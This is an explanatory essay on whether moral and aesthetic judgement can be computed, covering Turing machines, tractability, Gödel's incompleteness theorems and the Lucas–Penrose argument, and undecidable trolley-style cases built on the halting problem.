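# Can moral and aesthetic judgement be computed?

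## What it would mean to compute a judgement

A moral judgement is a decision about whether an act is right or wrong, and an aesthetic judgement is a decision about whether something is beautiful, graceful or dull. Many philosophers, artists and lawyers have held that no one could reduce such judgements to an algorithm, a fixed set of steps that a machine could carry out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) traces the opposite hope to Ramon Llull, a Catalan philosopher who around 1300 wanted a mechanical technique for answering questions about, among other things, the nature of goodness. In 1685 Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz imagined a method by which people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right, and he hoped it would work for ethics as well as for mathematics. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal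 Autonomous Weapons* (Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, 2014) discusses a modern version of this hope, in proposals to program the Geneva Conventions into autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action.

Maria has promised to help her brother move house this morning. On the way she passes a stranger whose car has broken down on an empty road, and if she stops she will miss the move. May she break the promise? In an aesthetic case, a painter has put a large grey barn on the left of a canvas and one small red figure at the far right. Is the painting balanced?

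Each case ends in a verdict, such as "she may stop" or "it is balanced", which is the output of the judgement. The process is everything that went on in the judge to reach that verdict, such as picturing the brother waiting among his boxes or feeling the red figure pull against the barn. The theory of computation deals with outputs, and much of the disagreement over whether judgement is computable comes from confusing the output with the process.

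### Algorithms, Turing machines and formal systems

An algorithm is a finite list of exact instructions. Anyone who follows them without error gets the right result after finitely many steps, and could do so with paper and pencil and no insight or ingenuity. Norton, in *Paradoxes of Impossibility*, compares an algorithm to a recipe so complete that it leaves the cook nothing to invent. Norton also gives an example of instructions that are not an algorithm: to find a number equal to the sum of its smaller factors, pick a number, check it, and pick another if it fails. These instructions include no method for picking the numbers. Similarly, "Weigh the promise against the stranger's need" is sensible advice, but it is not an algorithm because it gives no method of weighing.

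In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced this loose idea with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device with a paper tape divided into cells and a head that moves along it one cell at a time. The head is always in one of a finite number of states. The machine's program is a finite list of instructions. Each instruction specifies, for a given state and the symbol being read, which symbol to write, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next. Norton's program for adding 4 and 3 has three instructions. The tape starts with four A's, a blank cell and three more A's, and the head starts on the leftmost A.

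1. In state 1, on an A: erase it, move right, go into state 2.
2. In state 2, on an A: leave it, move right, stay in state 2.
3. In state 2, on a blank: write an A, move right, go into state 3.

There is no instruction for state 3, so the machine halts with seven A's in a row on the tape. An ordinary computer does everything by manipulating symbols in roughly this way. Turing gave his machine unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* points out that a function can therefore count as computable even if computing it would take more memory than all the atoms in the universe could supply.

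Moral and aesthetic cases fit this scheme once someone has turned them into symbols. A digital photograph of the barn painting is a string of numbers, and a written account of Maria's morning is a string of letters. A set of verdicts is then a function that pairs each coded case with an output, perhaps 1 for "permissible" and 0 for "wrong". But the coding can leave out relevant information. If the right answer depends on whether another car is likely to pass, and the account omits this, no program can recover it.

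The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is the claim that a Turing machine can work out anything that a step-by-step method can. The main evidence is that very different attempts to define "step-by-step method" all picked out the same functions. Nobody has found a counterexample. The thesis is not quite a theorem, because "step-by-step method" is an informal notion, and Turing placed a close relative of the thesis somewhere between a theorem and a definition.

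Church and Turing were concerned with what a human clerk could do by rote, but people often take their thesis to cover more. Mole (2025), in *Computational Complexity*, states it as a claim about any physically possible system, brains included. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats that as a different and still open claim, which depends on the laws of physics. The original thesis applies to Maria if she reaches her verdict by following a method, but not if she just sees what to do. In that case, anyone arguing that her brain must be computable needs premises from physics.

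A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of proof that a machine could check step by step. A simple one for ethics might have the axiom "breaking a promise is wrong unless someone is in danger". If we add the premise that the stranger is in no danger, it follows that Maria would do wrong to stop. Formal systems are closely related to algorithms, since a machine can list every theorem of a formal system one after another. But many algorithms contain no axioms about their subject, and this difference matters when asking whether judgement follows rules.

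### Codifiable, computable, tractable

Someone who says that taste cannot be reduced to rules might mean any of three things. They might mean that taste is not codifiable, so nobody can write it down as a usable list of explicit rules or principles. They might mean that it is not computable, so no algorithm, even one that nobody could state as rules, gives the right verdict for every input. Or they might mean that it is not tractable, so an algorithm exists but would need an unrealistic amount of time or memory.

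Face recognition shows that an algorithm for a task can be very different from rules a person could learn and apply. Most people can pick out their sister in a crowd, but nobody can write down rules that would let a stranger do it. Yet phones recognise their owners. Engineers achieved this by training a network on a great many photographs, adjusting its numerical weights until the outputs came out right, rather than by discovering the rules. The finished program is an algorithm, a finite list of exact arithmetical steps that could be carried out by hand over several lifetimes, but no one could learn or apply its millions of weights as a principle. Such programs make mistakes, so they show only that a machine can come very close to a skill that no one has codified. That is enough to show that "no machine can do it" does not follow from "no one can state the rules".

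Writing down the rules for a judgement doesn't guarantee that it can be computed. "Keep your promises unless keeping them would do much more harm than breaking them" is short and explicit, but someone still has to judge what counts as much more harm.

*On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) illustrates tractability with a salad bar. If a diner scores each ingredient separately and takes everything above a certain score, the work grows in proportion to the number of ingredients, so 1,000 ingredients take 1,000 tastings. But the resulting salad may combine pineapple with sun-dried tomatoes, which are delicious separately and horrible together. To be sure of the best salad, the diner must consider every combination, and *n* ingredients allow 2ⁿ − 1 of them. Thirty ingredients make 1,073,741,823 possible salads, which would take about 34 years to imagine at one per second.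 At a billion salads per second, fifty ingredients would take 13 days, and by the same arithmetic a hundred would take some 40 trillion years.

Computer scientists usually draw the line at polynomial time. A problem is tractable if some algorithm solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as *n*² or *n*³. Growth like 2ⁿ is on the wrong side. (Problems that no single algorithm answers correctly for every input, such as the halting problem, are worse than intractable, and logicians call them undecidable.)

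The barn painting is like the salad in that its balance belongs to the whole arrangement, not to the barn or the figure alone. But the diner had to find the best combination, whereas the critic only has to judge the painting on the wall, which may be far easier. The computer scientist Aaronson (2011) notes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* that if a polynomial-time algorithm could recognise great art, then composing great art would belong to the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check, however long they take to find.

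All results of this kind call for caution, because complexity theorists normally measure the worst case. Mole's example is the video game Tetris, where certain questions about how best to place a sequence of blocks are provably among the hard problems. The proof relies on sequences that mathematicians designed to be hard, and it has little bearing on how well someone can play with the blocks that actually turn up. Moral problems might also be hard in the worst case but easier in the cases people actually face.

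### Four things a machine might be asked to do

"Can a machine make moral judgements?" covers at least four questions.

1. Can it predict a judge's verdicts? Here the target is whatever Maria, or a panel of critics, would in fact decide.
2. Can it give verdicts that competent judges accept, even if they would have decided otherwise themselves?
3. Can it reach the correct verdict? This one presupposes that there is a correct verdict to reach.
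4. Can it judge as a person does, by a similar process, with understanding and for the right reasons?

A program that succeeds on one of these questions may fail on another. One that perfectly predicted a corrupt magistrate's verdicts would be wrong as often as the magistrate was. Judges can also accept bad answers and reject good ones, as the philosopher Block pointed out about conversation in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Joseph Weizenbaum's imitation psychiatrist was a program of about two hundred lines that picked out key words and returned stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges may also reject an intelligent machine because its style strikes them as machinish. The second question therefore specifies "competent" judges, and its answer depends heavily on who counts as competent. Somebody has to decide that without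 simply choosing the judges who agree.

Computability bears on the first three questions, because each is about a pattern of outputs. It has very little bearing on the fourth, because the theory treats two programs as equal if they compute the same function, even by different methods. Block's thesis is that two systems could behave alike in every possible situation and yet one be intelligent and the other not, because they process information differently. He allows for nonhuman intelligence, and gives the example of Martians who are clearly intelligent although their psychology differs from ours.

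### Three meanings of "subjective"

The most common argument that judgement cannot be computed is that it is subjective. "Subjective" has three meanings, each with different consequences for this argument.

Some verdicts depend on the judge's responses. Whether a soup is too salty for Maria depends on how it tastes to her, so the verdict is a fact about her. Such facts can be quite regular, and a cook who has fed her for a year may predict her complaints easily.

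People who say that a judgement cannot be computed sometimes mean that there is no agreed answer. Suppose two critics look at a painting of a barn and only one finds it lopsided. Their disagreement does not make either critic's verdicts uncomputable, but "the verdict on this painting" has no single meaning until someone specifies whose verdict, or how to combine several. Nor does disagreement show that there is no correct answer, since people can disagree about who wrote an unsigned letter even though that question has one.

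"Subjective" can also mean felt. A person who sees a small red figure balance a barn in a painting experiences that balance, while a machine that prints "balanced" may feel nothing. This is a serious objection to the claim that the machine judges as a person does, but its verdicts could still match a person's.

### Two facts that bound the debate

Any fixed assignment of verdicts to finitely many cases is computable, because a machine can look up each case's verdict in a table. Norton gives the example of a function on 1,000 possible inputs, which a list of 1,000 pairs specifies completely. A table works however subtle the verdicts are, and whether or not they follow a pattern.

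More real cases are finite in this sense than one might expect. There are 2²⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible digital photographs of a million pixels at 24 bits per pixel. That number has more than seven million digits, but a table with one verdict for each photograph would still be finite. Aaronson applies the same reasoning to conversation. Suppose two people never exchange more than 10²⁰ bits before one concludes that the other is conscious. Then a finite table could hold every possible history of their exchange and what the second person would say next. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but computability theory sets no limit on the size of a finite table.

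The other fact, by contrast, is that when there are infinitely many cases, most ways of assigning verdicts to them are uncomputable. Every program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs are countable, meaning that we can number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. We can then keep only the programs that give a verdict on every case, number the cases as well, and set out the results in a grid. Its top corner might look like this.

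| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Case 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | wrong | fine | fine | wrong |
| Program 2 | fine | fine | wrong | fine |
| Program 3 | wrong | wrong | wrong | fine |
| Program 4 | fine | wrong | fine | wrong |

Reversing each entry on the diagonal (wrong, fine, wrong, wrong, and so on) gives a new assignment that begins fine, wrong, fine, fine and continues without end. It differs from Program 1 on case 1, from Program 2 on case 2, and so on for every program, so no program computes it. The same argument works for any numbered list of assignments, so the assignments are uncountable. Programs can compute only countably many of them, which leaves uncountably many that no program computes. Englert and colleagues include a version of this argument in their paper on weapons to illustrate how widespread undecidability is.

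We learn little about Maria from either fact. The table's weakness is that someone has to fill it in. Roger Penrose, a physicist who thinks that human insight goes beyond computation, objected that one could as easily imagine a computer stocked with falsehoods: "How are we to tell which computer to trust?" Aaronson replies that this objection gives up on finding a task that computers cannot perform and retreats to asking what goes on inside them. He seems right about what machines can output, but Penrose's question is fair to ask of a table of moral verdicts, because whoever compiled it has already done the judging. The table does show that a critic of machine judgement cannot simply claim that the task is impossible where the cases are finite. On Aaronson's analysis, two positions remain. The critic can grant that the outputs might match and object to what lies behind them, or can argue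 that any program producing them would be impossibly large or slow, or too hard for anyone to write.

Some would even deny that it matters how the outputs are produced. In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar imagines a computer that replaces a person's brain and runs the body from an enormous set of spreadsheets. The computer finds each pattern of sensory signals in the first column, sends the muscles the entry in the second, and opens the sheet indicated in the third. Pelczar argues that cognition is just having the right outputs for the right inputs, which would mean that the lookup table thinks. Many philosophers would say instead that such a body has no mind.

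A different weakness of the counting argument is that it requires infinitely many cases, while a human judge will only face finitely many, each of limited length. Even if there were infinitely many cases, the fact that most functions are uncomputable wouldn't show that moral or aesthetic judgement is, because nearly all of those functions have no pattern. Addition also has infinitely many inputs, and a three-line program can compute it. Any language has only countably many sentences, so almost all uncomputable functions are impossible to describe, let alone propose as a standard of right and wrong. Some functions that people can describe, such as the halting problem, are also uncomputable. But to show that morality or taste is one of them, someone would have to identify a feature that makes it uncomputable, and the counting argument doesn't identify one.

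## Gödel's theorems and the claim that ethics is incomplete

In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published two incompleteness theorems about what formal systems can prove. Some philosophers have concluded from them that human minds are not machines, and others that no machine could prove every truth of ethics. *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* (Wolchover, 2026) gives the popular summary that there can be no mathematical "theory of everything". The theorems are narrower than that, and most of the difficulty in applying them to minds or morals comes from conditions that the summary leaves out.

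### The two theorems

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if, for every statement in its language, it proves either the statement or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the theorems roughly as follows.

- First theorem: if a formal system is consistent, a machine can list its axioms, and it contains enough arithmetic, then it is incomplete. Some statement in its language is neither provable nor refutable in it.
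- Second theorem: if a system meets the same conditions, with slightly more arithmetic, then it cannot prove that it is consistent.

Consistency matters because anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement and is trivially complete. A machine must be able to list the axioms because otherwise someone could declare every true statement about whole numbers an axiom, and the resulting system would be complete. For the first theorem, "enough arithmetic" can be as little as seven axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication. The system doesn't have to be about numbers, as long as those axioms can be translated into its language.

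A statement that is unprovable in one system can be proved in others, trivially in one that has it as an axiom, so neither theorem identifies a truth that nobody can prove. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, cannot prove its own consistency, but Gerhard Gentzen proved it in 1936 using a form of induction that goes beyond those axioms. Adding unprovable statements as axioms one at a time never makes a system complete, however, because each enlarged system still meets the theorems' conditions and has a new unprovable statement.

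### How to build the unprovable sentence

Take any system F that meets the conditions.

1. Give every symbol, formula and proof in F a code number, so that a machine can go from an expression to its number and back. Statements about proofs now have counterparts about numbers.
2. A machine can check whether a given sequence of formulas is a proof of a given formula, and F contains enough arithmetic to reproduce any such check. So there is an arithmetical formula that is true of two numbers *x* and *y* exactly when *x* codes a proof in F of the formula with code *y*. "Some *x* codes a proof of *y*" then expresses provability in F.
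3. A general method, which a machine can carry out, yields a sentence G for which F proves this equivalence: G holds if and only if no number codes a proof of G. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Kurt Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* (2024) presents G as an adaptation of the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", with "unprovable" in place of "false".
4. Suppose F proved G. Some number would code that proof, and F could check it, so F would also prove that G is provable. By the equivalence in step 3, F would then prove the negation of G and be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
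5. In that case no number codes a proof of G. But that is exactly what G is equivalent to, so if F is consistent, G is true.

The proof must also show that F does not refute G, and consistency alone does not guarantee this. A consistent F could prove that some number codes a proof of G while also proving, for each particular number, that it does not code one. Gödel excluded such systems by assuming something stronger than consistency. In 1936 J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that F can neither prove nor refute as long as F is consistent.

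The second theorem follows because step 4 is elementary reasoning about numbers, which F can reproduce. So F proves the conditional "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, and step 4 showed that it does not. This conditional is the weak point in the best-known philosophical use of the theorems.

### Lucas and Penrose on minds and machines

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) argued that the first theorem proves that minds are not machines. Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, the argument runs as follows.

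1. Suppose that some machine M can do everything a human mind can do, including recognising truths of arithmetic.
2. M has a definite set of starting assumptions and a definite set of operations. The arithmetical statements that it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system F.
3. F is consistent and contains enough arithmetic, so it has a Gödel sentence G, which M cannot produce as true.
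4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true.
5. So a person can do something that M cannot, which contradicts step 1.
6. M could have been any machine, so no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

An obvious answer is to build a second machine that has G as an extra axiom. Lucas replied that the second machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. A machine might instead add its own Gödel sentence automatically, then the Gödel sentence of the resulting system, and so on without end. But a finite rule generates all of those additions, so the system that includes them still meets the conditions of the theorem. Turing had pointed out that a person who defeats one machine has not defeated all machines at once. Lucas accepted this but thought it irrelevant. He compared the dispute to a game in which the mechanist must name one machine as a model of the mind, and the opponent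 then finds something that machine cannot do.

Lucas claimed much less for human beings than people often suppose. He allowed that machines can produce many truths of arithmetic "far better than human beings can". His argument required only that each machine fail to answer one question, and he called that question niggling, even trivial.

His paper also touches on morality in its last paragraph, though not in its argument. He wrote that if minds are not machines, we can begin to see how there could be room for morality without setting limits to science. He had in mind the old fear that a mechanical creature could not be a free moral agent. That fear is about what it takes to judge and act as a person does. Even if it is justified, a machine might still be able to give the right verdict on Maria's promise.

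### Would we know that we are consistent?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, there is wide consensus that the argument fails, and the standard reply goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960. The reply is that step 4 leaves out a premise. Gödel's reasoning shows that *if* F is consistent, then G is true. F proves that conditional too, so this gives the person no advantage over the machine. To conclude that G is true, the person must also know that F is consistent.

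This may be easy for a small, familiar system, but F is meant to capture everything a human mathematician could ever recognise as true, so it might be enormous. Experts have misjudged far simpler systems. In 1932 Church suggested to Gödel that the theorems would not apply to a system Church had devised, but Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that system inconsistent.

Lucas anticipated the objection and gave several answers. He granted that people contradict themselves, but argued that they treat contradictions as mistakes and withdraw them. An inconsistent system proves every statement, whereas a sane person does not assert everything. He also argued that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, so a mind may still argue informally for its own consistency from outside it. Finally, he held that we have to assume we are consistent to think at all.

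These answers give us good reason to carry on reasoning, but they don't establish what step 4 needs. Someone with inconsistent assumptions can avoid asserting everything because nobody has yet noticed the contradiction. Lucas himself mentions that people happily used the everyday idea of a set before it turned out to be inconsistent. If assuming consistency is enough, an engineer can give a machine the same assumption about F. This creates a new machine with a new Gödel sentence, but the person then needs a new assumption too.

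Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967. He argued that Gödel's results are compatible with my being a Turing machine, though I may be unable to find out which one. If I could identify the system that describes my own reasoning, and also knew that it was consistent, I could prove its Gödel sentence, which that system cannot prove. So I must lack at least one of those pieces of knowledge. In *Shadows of the mind* (1995), a review of Penrose's second book, Putnam similarly argued against Penrose that a program might generate all the mathematics that people can recognise as true and still be too complicated for anyone to see that it was sound.

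Penrose's 1994 book also contains an argument that does not require anyone to inspect a machine. Suppose a mathematician learns that system F captures all her reasoning. She knows that her reasoning is sound, meaning that it never leads to falsehood, so she knows that F is sound. She can see that F remains sound when the statement "I am F" is added, so she knows that the Gödel sentence of this enlarged system is true. But if F captures all her reasoning, the enlarged system should prove everything she now knows, and it cannot prove its own Gödel sentence. Penrose concluded that no such F exists.

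Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics*, found this the more interesting of Penrose's arguments but traced its fault to the premise that a reasoner knows her own reasoning to be sound. That premise leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not she is a machine, so it is the natural one to give up. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, a review of the same book, the logician Solomon Feferman (1995) corrected several of Penrose's technical statements. He also doubted that the theorems of a formal system are a good picture of how mathematicians think, since mathematicians find proofs by a mixture of trial, experience and insight. This objection also applies to any of Penrose's opponents who claim that mathematical thinking is nothing but formal derivation.

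The exchange leaves it open whether the mind is a machine. It removes one proof that it isn't.

### Gödel's either-or, and the AI proofs of 2026

Gödel himself was more careful, concluding in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind, even within pure mathematics, "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or there are absolutely unsolvable diophantine problems. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has solutions in whole numbers, and it is absolutely unsolvable if no proof the human mind could produce would settle it.

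If some machine produces exactly the arithmetic that human beings could ever prove, and all of it is true, then the machine's Gödel sentence is true but no human being could ever prove it. That sentence is equivalent to the claim that a certain diophantine equation has no solutions. If no such machine exists, the first alternative holds.

Gödel believed the first alternative, but he knew that his theorems did not prove it. He rejected the second on philosophical grounds, because he thought human reason would be irrational if it posed questions it could never answer. That seems a weak reason, since people can rationally ask how many hairs Julius Caesar had on his head, even though nobody will ever answer the question.

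In 2026 AI systems began to prove famous open problems in mathematics. Such a proof does not contradict Lucas if it can be written out formally and passes a computer proof checker. A proof checker works within a formal system, so a theorem that passes is provable in that system and cannot be its Gödel sentence, and Lucas had already granted that machines might outdo us nearly everywhere else. The proof does count heavily against the more common belief that finding a deep proof takes a kind of insight that no machine has.

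### Uzan's argument about ethics

The philosopher Elad Uzan applied the theorems to morality in "The incompleteness of ethics" (Aeon, 2025). (Roughly) Daily's *This incompleteness is all we have* reprints the opening. Uzan imagines an AI that sentences criminals, allocates medical resources and mediates between nations. He compares ethical theories to physical ones. Newton derived a great many consequences from a few laws of motion, and a utilitarian derives verdicts about particular acts from the principle that one should maximise overall wellbeing. On Uzan's account, an AI extends such a theory to new and complicated cases without adding moral principles of its own. He then asks whether there could be true ethical propositions that no machine could prove, and argues that Gödel's result has deep consequences for ethics.

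Gödel's theorems show that for each suitable system there is a truth that this system cannot prove. They do not show that there is a truth that no system can prove. Similarly, for every whole number there is a larger one, but no whole number is larger than all the others. A truth that one machine cannot prove may therefore still be provable by another.

Uzan also worries that moral judgement draws on intuition, historical awareness and context, and that these resist formalisation. Many philosophers share this worry, but it undermines the argument from Gödel. The theorems apply only to formal systems, so they don't apply to ethics if ethics cannot be formalised. To get an incompleteness result for ethics, we have to suppose that someone has already turned a moral theory into axioms.

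### A device that looks for contradictions

Suppose someone has done so, and call the theory T. It contains arithmetic and the moral axiom that switching on a device is permissible if and only if the device never harms anyone. It also accurately describes a box that lists T's theorems and compares each new one with all the earlier ones. If the box ever finds a statement and its negation, it gives a painful shock to the person wired to it. Otherwise it does nothing. Is it permissible to switch on the box?

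If T is consistent, the box runs for ever without finding anything, nobody gets hurt, and switching it on is permissible. But within T, "switching it on is permissible" is equivalent to "T is consistent", which T cannot prove, by the second theorem. T also cannot prove that switching it on is wrong, unless it proves something false about what the box will find. That switching it on is permissible is therefore a true moral statement that a machine confined to T could not prove, so the answer to Uzan's question, on the modest reading, is yes.

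A person with a finger on the switch has to decide whether T is consistent. If the mathematics in T is Peano arithmetic, and the moral axiom adds no contradiction, she can rely on Gentzen's proof, and so can a second machine with Gentzen's form of induction among its axioms. If T contains Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, a system strong enough for all ordinary mathematics, she will probably rely on the fact that mathematicians have used it for about a century and nobody has found a contradiction. A machine can weigh the same evidence. If T contained every principle that she would accept in a proof, she would be no more able than the first machine to prove T consistent.

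She might reasonably press the switch anyway. People don't normally require proof that an act is harmless, and a contradiction in well-tested mathematics is less likely than many risks they accept every day. But then her verdict is that the act is permissible given the evidence, and a machine can reach that verdict by the same reasoning.

The example also depends on the word "ever", and a real box would wear out. If it stops after a million steps, T can prove the correct answer by a calculation that covers every step, so the example no longer contains an unprovable truth.

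### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

In the example, a person who takes T to be consistent can draw a conclusion that cannot be proved in T. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) base a theorem about AI systems on a similar difference in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, a paper for the 2026 Symposium on Foundations of Responsible Computing (FORC). Such a system receives a problem and either answers it or abstains. The paper defines three properties.

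- It is accurate if it never gives a false answer. It may abstain as often as it likes.
- A group of people trusts it if everyone in the group assumes that it is accurate.
- It has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance above zero of solving that problem too.

Their main result is that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level in these senses. The proof uses the task of deciding whether a computer program is well-behaved, meaning that it stops on every input. Given any system A, they construct a new program that takes two inputs, another program P and a supposed record of A examining P. The new program first checks whether the record is genuine and ends with A certifying P as well-behaved. If the record fails this check, the new program stops at once; otherwise, it runs P on the same two inputs and then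 gives a different output from P's.

If A is accurate, the constructed program always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly certified that P stops. But an accurate A can never certify the constructed program. If it did, someone could give the program a record of that certification together with a copy of itself, and the program would have to output something different from its own output. So A must give no verdict on the program, although anyone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that it always stops.

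That proof assumes that A is accurate, a premise the onlookers accept on trust, without evidence. If A is not accurate, the proof fails. The theorem also doesn't depend on the onlookers being human. A second machine that assumed A to be accurate could write the same proof, and would have its own unanswerable program. Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their result from that of Lucas and Penrose, and say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system.

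They extend the result in several ways. One version relaxes the accuracy requirement by letting the system estimate the probability that a program stops, provided the estimate is within 0.25 of the true probability. There is still a program that provably stops with probability at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. Another version sets a time limit. For some programs there is a short proof that they do not stop within a given number of steps, but an accurate system has to run for nearly that many steps before it can answer.

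The version closest to ethics concerns whether a program ever enters a "harmful" state. Here too, an accurate and trusted system must abstain on a case that the people who trust it can settle. But somebody has to list the harmful states beforehand, so the system doesn't judge what counts as harm. The result is also about the worst case, and Panigrahy and Sharan point out that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The cases it must leave unanswered refer back to the system itself, unlike Maria's promise.

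### How much arithmetic does ethics need?

A moral theory can use numbers without containing enough arithmetic for Gödel's theorems to apply. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger showed that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, and that a machine can decide whether any statement in it is true. Suppose a hospital has 100 units of blood and a rule to save as many patients as possible. Twenty-five patients need 2 units each and fifteen need 5 units each. The most it can save is 35, by treating all of the first group and ten of the second. Multiplying by a fixed number such as 2 or 5 is repeated addition, so the problem can be expressed in Presburger's theory.

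Some moral theories need multiplication, for instance to weigh each possible outcome by its probability, but this need not make them incomplete. The logician Alfred Tarski showed that the elementary theory of the real numbers, with both addition and multiplication, is complete, and he gave a method for deciding every statement in it. One such statement might be that an operation has a higher expected benefit than a drug whenever the operation's chance of success is above 70 per cent. Gödel's theorem does not apply to Tarski's theory because the theory's language cannot define the whole numbers within the reals.

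If a utilitarian defined the right act as the one with the greatest expected wellbeing, and could state every choice in Tarski's language, the resulting theory would have no gaps of Gödel's kind. It might still be a bad theory, and someone would have to supply the probabilities and the amounts of wellbeing, but these serious difficulties are unrelated to incompleteness.

A consistent moral theory is incomplete if it includes the ordinary arithmetic of whole numbers and a machine can list its axioms. The same is true of a theory of any other subject. The statements that Gödel's proof shows such a theory can neither prove nor disprove are about numbers, and a moral one appears among them only if someone ties a moral verdict to a statement about numbers, as the example in the box does. All the moral content of that example is in the axiom about not harming people, which causes no difficulty,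 and the hard part is determining whether a search through theorems will ever succeed.

Familiar moral dilemmas differ from Gödel sentences. Suppose a formal theory of ethics leaves open whether Maria may break her promise in order to help the stranger. The theory probably has no axiom for weighing promises against strangers in need. This is ordinary incompleteness, and adding an axiom would close the gap, although people would disagree about which one to add. There is no such disagreement about a Gödel sentence, because anyone who accepts that the system is consistent can prove that the sentence is true.

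If there is a mathematical parallel to Maria's case, it is the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets. The standard axioms of set theory neither prove nor refute it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that, unlike with a Gödel sentence, there is no indication whether it is true, false or neither. People who think that some dilemmas have no right answer might say the same about those dilemmas. But they would need a moral argument for it, because we can't infer anything about promises from the independence of one mathematical statement.

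Uzan's picture of a machine that works out the consequences of fixed moral principles fits a program with such principles written into it, but not a trained neural network of the kind that now answers people's moral questions. Like the face-recognition program, such a network has no list of axioms and doesn't search for a proof before it answers. Lucas would say that some formal system still describes what the network does, and in a sense he would be right. But the theorems of that system would be statements such as "given this description of Maria's morning, the network outputs 'she may stop'", which anyone can settle by running the network. The network may give a wrong verdict or contradict an earlier one, but neither error comes from being unable to prove a true moral statement.

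## Moral problems that no algorithm solves, or none solves in time

In 1936 Turing found a limit that, unlike Gödel's, applies to every program, whether or not it works from axioms. Some philosophers and computer scientists have used this limit to construct moral problems that no algorithm solves in every case. Others have studied moral problems that a computer could solve, but only after running for a few billion years.

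### The halting problem

A program that adds 4 and 3 finishes, or halts, but one that counts upwards without limit runs forever. It can be very hard to tell whether a program will halt. For example, a program could try every combination of positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* with exponents *n* from 3 upwards, and halt only if it finds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ. This program never halts, but nobody could prove that for more than three centuries, until Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 1994.

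The halting problem is to write a single program that correctly determines, for any program P and input *x*, whether P halts on *x*. There is a short proof that no such program exists.

1. Suppose that there is one, and call it H.
2. Use H to build another program, D. When someone gives D the text of a program P, it asks H whether P halts with its own text as input. If H answers yes, D goes into an endless loop. If H answers no, D stops.
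3. Now give D its own text. If D halts, then H answered yes, so D loops for ever. If D doesn't halt, then H answered no, so D stops. Both cases are contradictory, so H cannot exist.

One could run P and watch. If P halts, the watcher eventually finds out, but if it never halts, the watcher waits for ever without an answer. A partial checker can recognise programs that run straight through, with no loops or jumps, and correctly report that they halt. But as Englert and colleagues point out, every checker gives a wrong answer or none in infinitely many cases.

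The theorem is about all programs at once. For any single program and input, some algorithm gives the right answer, because either "print yes" or "print no" is correct, though we may not know which. So no individual case is undecidable, and neither is any individual moral choice.

### Four trolleys and an engineer

In the trolley problem, a thought experiment in ethics, someone must decide whether to divert a runaway trolley from one group of people towards another. Englert and colleagues give four versions. In the simplest, the trolley is heading for some children, and you can switch it to a track where men are working. There may be no clearly right choice.

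In the next version, the trolley is heading for an empty track, but a notorious villain is standing at the switch, ready to send it towards the workers. You are too far away to do anything except shoot her. Unknown to you, she is about to renounce evil and leave the switch alone. In another version, she is already pulling the lever, but it is jammed with rust, which you also don't know. In both versions it would be right not to shoot, but neither a person nor a robot could recognise this, because the decisive fact hasn't happened yet or is hidden.

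The last version removes those obstacles. The villain says she has reformed. She has built an automatic controller for the repaired switch, and she delivers it in person with its complete source code. A robot must decide whether to detain her. If no sequence of signals could ever make the software send a train down a track where people are working, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. If some sequence could, the robot must keep her in custody. Exactly one choice is right, and the case involves no hidden information or chance, but no algorithm makes that choice correctly for every program she might have written.

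To see why, suppose the robot could do it. Someone who wants to know whether a program B halts on an input *y* could then write a controller that runs B on *y* and, if B halts, sends the next train at the workers. This controller is dangerous if and only if B halts on *y*, so the robot could solve the halting problem by judging the controller's author.

Englert and colleagues prove that the halting problem remains even if the engineer promises that her software runs in linear time. Such software always finishes within a time proportional to the length of its input, so it can't loop forever.

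1. Take any program B and input *y*, as before.
2. Write a controller that, after receiving *n* signals, runs B on *y* for *n* steps and no more.
3. If B halts within those *n* steps, the controller sends the train at the workers. Otherwise it routes the train safely and stops.

This controller always finishes promptly, but some sequence of signals will make it kill people if and only if B eventually halts on *y*. The promise limits the length of each run, but there are still infinitely many possible inputs, and the robot has to account for all of them.

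A real controller would receive only sequences of limited length. If it reset itself after every 300 yes-or-no signals, the robot could in principle try every sequence, and the problem would be decidable. But there are 2³⁰⁰ sequences of that length, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so trying them all would take too long in practice.

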